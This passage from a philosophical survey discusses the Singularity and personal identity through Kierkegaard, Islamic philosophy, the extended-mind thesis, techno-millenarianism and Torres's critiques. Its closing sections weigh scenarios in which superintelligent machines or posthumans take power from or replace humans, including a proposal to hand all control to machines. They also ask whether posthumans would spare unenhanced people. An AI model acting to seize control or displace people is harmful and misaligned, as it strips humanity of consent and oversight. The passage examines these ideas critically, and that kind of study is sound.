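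Vallor takes some hope from the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who argued in 1984 that people often start to value an activity again once a machine has nearly replaced it. Home cooking gained prestige after the microwave oven, and treadmills did not end running outdoors. These revivals depended on people having the time and freedom to do things the slow way. People might lack both if they had to keep up with greater minds that were changing the world quickly.

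### The self as a task

Dobre and García Pavón (2024), in *Individual Singularity versus “Singularity”*, object to describing a self by its capacities at all. Their title uses an older meaning of "singularity", the quality that makes one individual unlike any other. Drawing on the nineteenth-century Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, they argue that the only real singularity is a human person.

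In *The Sickness unto Death* (1849), Kierkegaard defined the self as a relation that relates itself to itself. He thought every human being combines opposites, such as necessity and freedom, the finite and the infinite, and time and eternity. For example, a woman with a quick temper might become a patient teacher. She did not choose the temper, and the teaching is so far only a possibility. In Kierkegaard's sense, she becomes a self not just by having both but by taking a stand on them, such as by admitting that the temper is her own and committing to teach anyway.

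Kierkegaard calls this activity "spirit", by which he does not mean a ghostly substance inside the body. Nobody completes it, because each new choice requires the person to take it up again. "Anxiety" is the mood in which she notices that she is free and that nothing in her past settles what she will do. To act, she must make what he calls a qualitative leap.

Hegel taught that a change in quantity can become a change in quality, as when water cools degree by degree and then freezes. Kierkegaard denied this, calling it a superstition to think that steady increase could ever produce a leap to a new quality.

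Dobre and García Pavón argue that belonging to a species gives each individual more or less of things such as strength, memory and years of life, and that the individual decides what to make of them. Technology might multiply all of these without making anyone more of a self. They conclude that what transhumanists call the Singularity concerns the species and not the individual.

They also argue that no machine could become a self. A machine might choose between two options by calculation, but it could not love or sin, the free acts they consider most distinctive of persons. By sin they mean knowingly choosing to betray the trust of someone who loves you and on whom your existence depends.

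Dobre and García Pavón wrongly attribute Vinge's 1993 essay to Kurzweil. They also describe the Singularity as a brain without a body, which fits some kinds of uploading but not implants or improved biological brains. Their case against machines depends on the belief that conscience connects each person with something eternal, so it gives readers who do not share that belief little reason to think that only human beings can make moral choices.

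The idea of the self as a task survives these problems and raises a difficulty for Kurzweil. He expects people to change their bodies and personalities at will, at first in virtual reality. Kierkegaard described a form of despair in which someone gets lost among possibilities because he stays with none of them long enough to make it real. A person who could change personality every morning might never become anyone in particular. She would still be responsible for her choices, so the new powers would not remove the task, but they could make it much easier to avoid.

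The same idea makes Vinge's image of the self as a thimbleful of dye in the Atlantic less worrying. If a self is what someone does with her past, it matters less how little of the later mind comes from that past. A mind that still kept a promise it made as a human would be continuing the old task, however few of its memories were human. Merging looks worse on this view, because the task belongs to an individual, and after a merger there may be no individual whose task it is.

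Kierkegaard's account doesn't help someone decide whether to be uploaded, because he describes how to live as a self without explaining what it takes for a self to survive. Two copies of the quick-tempered teacher could each accept her past and try to keep her promises, but they would still be two people.

### Self-awareness as presence

The philosopher Muhammad Faruque looks at the same question from within Islamic philosophy in *Immortality through AI?* (2026). He praises Kurzweil's concern for health, knowledge and love, but rejects patternism because he thinks it leaves out consciousness and the relationships that make up a human life.

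Islamic philosophers describe the self or soul, the *nafs*, as a *barzakh* (literally a barrier) where the spiritual and material worlds meet. It therefore shares in the spirit's awareness and love as well as the body's heaviness and disharmony. Each person also has a *fitra*, an original nature beneath their ordinary impulses that God has given and that accords with God's oneness. It provides a standard of human perfection that different societies can pursue through their own customs.

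Like Kurzweil, Faruque thinks the self can grow without limit, but he adds that it can grow upwards, downwards or sideways. For him, an increase in capacity is an enhancement only if it brings a person closer to what she ought to be, so someone who gained a million times her present memory and used it to cheat her neighbours would have grown in the wrong direction.

Faruque's argument about consciousness relies on the idea of presence, a form of awareness that does not depend on any image or description. A woman who recognises herself in a photograph knows herself through an image, and she could be mistaken if she has a twin. The twelfth-century Persian philosopher Suhrawardi argued that her basic awareness of herself cannot come through an image, because an image would be an object to her, an "it", and she could recognise it as herself only if she was already aware of herself.

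Faruque concludes that algorithms cannot reproduce consciousness, because they only process representations. Patternism treats the self as a set of such representations, so in his view a perfect copy of the patterns in someone's brain would leave out the most important thing about her.

A patternist can agree with Suhrawardi, who gives a good reason to deny that people know themselves by consulting an inner picture. A dance has a pattern, even though the dancer does not perform it by looking at a diagram of her steps. Self-awareness might similarly be a structured activity that another system could also carry out. Faruque can rule this out only with his further claim that consciousness is not physical, which patternists reject.

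He also argues that future AI will differ from present computers only in speed and efficiency, because both move electric charge through silicon and follow algorithms. But two systems made of the same materials can have different abilities. The nerve cells of a worm and a person work on much the same chemical principles, yet people have abilities that no worm would gain by thinking faster.

Faruque has a stronger argument when he warns against extrapolating from small repairs. Some artificial limbs now exchange signals with the brain, which gives users finer control and a sense of where the limb is. This shows that silicon can restore part of the nervous system, but not that it could take over all of it while the person remained conscious.

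Faruque's account of relationships may be the most useful part of his critique. He calls the self "anthropocosmic", meaning that it exists through its ties to other people and to the natural world. Suppose a scanner records a village doctor's brain, and engineers start the copy three hundred years later in an otherwise empty data centre. Her patients, her family and the village are gone. Faruque could say that much of her self is gone too, even if the recording is perfect.

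A patternist would answer that the doctor has survived but is bereaved, as a refugee may be after losing her home and everyone in it. This is reasonable as an answer about survival, but it concedes that keeping the pattern is not enough to give the doctor back her life. Kurzweil presents enhancement mainly as an individual's choice. If Faruque is right about relationships, whether that choice turns out well depends heavily on what happens to everyone else.

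### A story of the end and of salvation

Faruque also calls Kurzweil's outlook a form of techno-millenarianism. Millenarians expect a coming event to destroy or perfect the world. Kurzweil sometimes invites the comparison. He thinks God does not yet exist but will emerge as intelligence spreads and the universe becomes aware of itself. He also predicts that machines will pray and meditate, and that people will be able to call up spiritual experiences at will.

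There are historical links as well as resemblances. According to Faruque, Oliver Krüger's history *Virtual Immortality* (2021) reserves the term "pioneer" for thinkers such as the biologist Julian Huxley and Teilhard, a priest and palaeontologist, who each spent decades on a philosophy of humanity's future. Teilhard expected minds to converge at an "Omega Point" of spiritual unity. The organised movement developed in California from the 1960s around the futurist Fereidoun Esfandiary, the psychedelics campaigner Timothy Leary and Robert Ettinger, who promoted freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them.

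*Neosubstantivism as Cosmotechnics* (Vaccari, 2020) treats the Singularity as a myth that gives technology a cosmic role earlier ages gave to divine or natural forces. The philosopher Émile Torres writes more bluntly of a "TESCREAL religion" in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). The acronym stands for transhumanism and six related movements, which Torres considers the dominant outlook in Silicon Valley.

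Torres's example is "AI 2040", a proposal in which people willingly give all power to trustworthy superintelligent machines. Torres calls it an "eschatological scheme", a doctrine about the last days. People's only role is to build the machine, tell it to create paradise and hand over control.

A belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. In 1931 the Belgian priest Georges Lemaître proposed that the universe began in an extremely dense state. The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked such theories partly because they reminded him of Genesis, but neither that likeness nor Lemaître's being a priest was evidence against the theory. In 1965 radio astronomers reported faint radiation of the kind a hot, dense beginning would have left behind, and most cosmologists came to accept it.

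The resemblance affects how much weight the believers' confidence deserves. Suppose 60 per cent of people who dread death would expect the Singularity if the evidence for it were good, and 50 per cent would expect it if the evidence were poor. Learning that one of them expects it should then raise the odds that the evidence is good by a factor of only 1.2 (0.6 ÷ 0.5). Kurzweil, who would be 97 at his predicted date of 2045, advises people to use each medical advance to stay alive until the next. His personal stake is a reason to check his reasoning with particular care rather than dismiss it unexamined.

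Sandberg complains that "we cannot predict" can end a discussion just as "the Will of God" does. This objection is more damaging because it concerns what people do with the belief. It applies to any claim about the Singularity that no outcome could disprove, such as saying only that a new reality will begin and that nobody can say anything about it. Kurzweil's forecast that implants will connect the neocortex to the cloud in the 2030s escapes the objection because people will be able to check it by 2040.

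The sociologist James Hughes, whose work Faruque also draws on, lists four dangerous tendencies in millennial thinking. Believers may expect a perfect future, become preoccupied with doom, decide that nothing they do will matter, or see themselves as uniquely responsible for bringing the new age about. These are faults in how people hold a belief, and someone could have all four and still be right about the Singularity.

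The comparison with religion also helps with selfhood, because theologians faced the problem of duplicates long before anyone imagined uploading. If God could bring a dead man back by giving his consciousness to a new body, God could give it to several bodies at once. The English philosopher Samuel Clarke raised this difficulty in a published dispute with Anthony Collins in the early eighteenth century, and took it to show that a person must have an immaterial soul. Believers can trust God to keep track of the soul or to make only one new body, but customers of an uploading company would have no such assurance.

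### Minds that already include tools

All these critics compare future beings with human beings as they are now. Other writers doubt that there has ever been an unaided human being for technology to enhance or break from. In *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003), the philosopher Andy Clark argued that human brains are unusual in how readily they make tools part of their thinking. For example, a man who is asked whether he knows the time will probably say yes before he looks at his watch.

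Clark had developed the idea with Chalmers in a 1998 paper, *The Extended Mind*. They imagine that Inga wants to visit a museum and remembers its address. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, wants to go too and looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers count it as part of his mind.

Gardels (2026), in *We Are Already Post-Human*, reports the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles's argument that the self-contained individual of Enlightenment philosophy never existed. People would die without their gut bacteria, and rich societies could not transport food or fly aeroplanes without computers. In her view, people and machines already share much of their thinking and decision-making.

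Gardels also quotes Kevin Kelly's recent remark that "we are already in the Singularity", by which Kelly means that people and machines are fusing gradually and will never cross a sudden threshold. In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, Herbrechter (2026) rejects even the story that "we" used to be human and are now becoming posthuman. He regards that story as transhumanism under another name.

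Enhancement and discontinuity both need a starting point, but one objection is that tools have shaped people throughout their history, so no stage of that history is the natural one. In line with this view, Gardels describes the human being in *The Evolution Of What It Means To Be Human* as a node of constantly changing interactions. Some conclude that there is nothing for the Singularity to enhance or break.

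That conclusion does not follow, because a baseline that changes can still be used for comparison. English has never had a fixed form, and each generation of its speakers has understood the one before, yet few people today can read *Beowulf* without lessons. To ask whether the Singularity would cause a break in understanding, it is enough to compare greater minds with people alive at the time who have not changed themselves, whatever tools those people use.

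The argument from tools therefore only moves the break. The important difference is now between ways of relying on a tool, rather than between people and their tools. Clark and Chalmers gave four reasons for counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind: he consults it regularly, can get at the information easily, trusts it without checking, and wrote each entry himself after deciding that it was true.

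A woman who relied on a superintelligence for answers could meet the first three conditions, but she would fail the fourth if she had never been able to judge the answers herself. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether the fourth condition was necessary. If it isn't, she and the machine together might count as one mind that understood a trillion-step proof. But if she were disconnected from the machine, she couldn't explain why the theorem was true.

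Hayles herself gives a reason not to treat the past as a guide. In *The end of being human*, she describes computational media as the first technologies with cognitive abilities, because they can take in information, interpret it and act on it. Earlier tools such as pens did not interpret anything, so they never reached conclusions that their owners could not follow. Thousands of years of success with them are therefore weak evidence about computational media.

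Her example of gut bacteria is also less comforting than it sounds. The bacteria live in a close and successful partnership with people but understand nothing about them. Human beings could have the same kind of partnership with greater minds, in which each side would need the other but only the greater minds would understand what was happening.

If Otto's notebook is part of Otto, as Clark holds, then the self never stopped at the skin, and adding a device does not in itself threaten it. Clark describes a "soft self", a shifting coalition of brain, body and tools with no inner core, so an enhanced person would have no core to lose. But this also makes it harder to say who benefits when the coalition becomes almost entirely machine, since there is no core for the new parts to serve.

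### Improvement or replacement

If no sharp line separates people from their technology, a world of machines can easily be described as a later stage of humanity. Torres thinks describing it this way can hide the fact that people would be gone. In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has no further role. Torres notes that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace people.

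AI successionists, as Torres (2026) describes them in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, would let separately built machines take over from people. The more common hope, Torres says, is that posthumans will be "extensions of us", people who have transformed themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres argues that pursuing this hope is just as likely to end with biological humans disappearing.

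The dispute depends partly on what "humanity" means, as Torres (2025) points out in a footnote to *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*. In the narrow sense it means our species, and in the broad sense it also includes whatever descends from us. Suppose that in 2300 a trillion posthumans are flourishing and the last member of *Homo sapiens* has died. Two historians who agreed about every event could still disagree about whether humanity had enhanced itself or become extinct.

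Even with clearer definitions, people who upload themselves would not know whether they were going to survive. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, uses the problem of duplicates to argue that an uploaded mind would not be the original person. If Torres is right, people who upload themselves to become posthuman are also creating successors, whatever they intend.

Not everyone who wants to be radically transformed accepts uploading. The investor Peter Thiel, whom Torres discusses, wants technology to change people's hearts, minds and whole bodies, but he said of uploading, "I don't want just a computer program that simulates me."

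Torres's own ethical theory limits the objection. On that theory, extinction is bad only because of how it happens, for example through suffering or early death. A world without people is not a further loss, so the end of the species would not be bad if everyone freely decided not to have children. The same should be true if everyone either chose enhancement or lived out an ordinary life and died of old age. Torres must therefore object to force, suffering or early death in the transition, and not just to posthumans coming after people.

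Consent seems to be the main issue. Torres claims that practically none of the 8.3 billion people alive want superintelligent machines or digital posthumans to take over. This is an overstatement, but the people planning such a future are certainly a tiny minority. A change that others impose on someone might still benefit her, but replacing her with a more capable being does not enhance her.

Some people think posthumans and unenhanced people could live side by side, which Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres finds it implausible because unenhanced people would contribute nothing that posthumans could not do better, and would use resources that posthumans might want for other purposes.

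The claim that posthumans would not spare humans assumes that they would keep only what was useful to them. Human beings preserve old churches and pay to protect wolves, and posthumans who had once been human might care about their relatives. Sparing people could also require very few resources. A civilisation spanning a hundred billion stars could leave them the Sun and give up only a hundred-billionth of its stars.

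Posthumans might not protect people who stayed as they are, even if doing so took little effort. A road builder could save an anthill by moving the route a few metres, but hardly any do. Unenhanced people would need posthumans to care about them, or enough power of their own to insist on terms.
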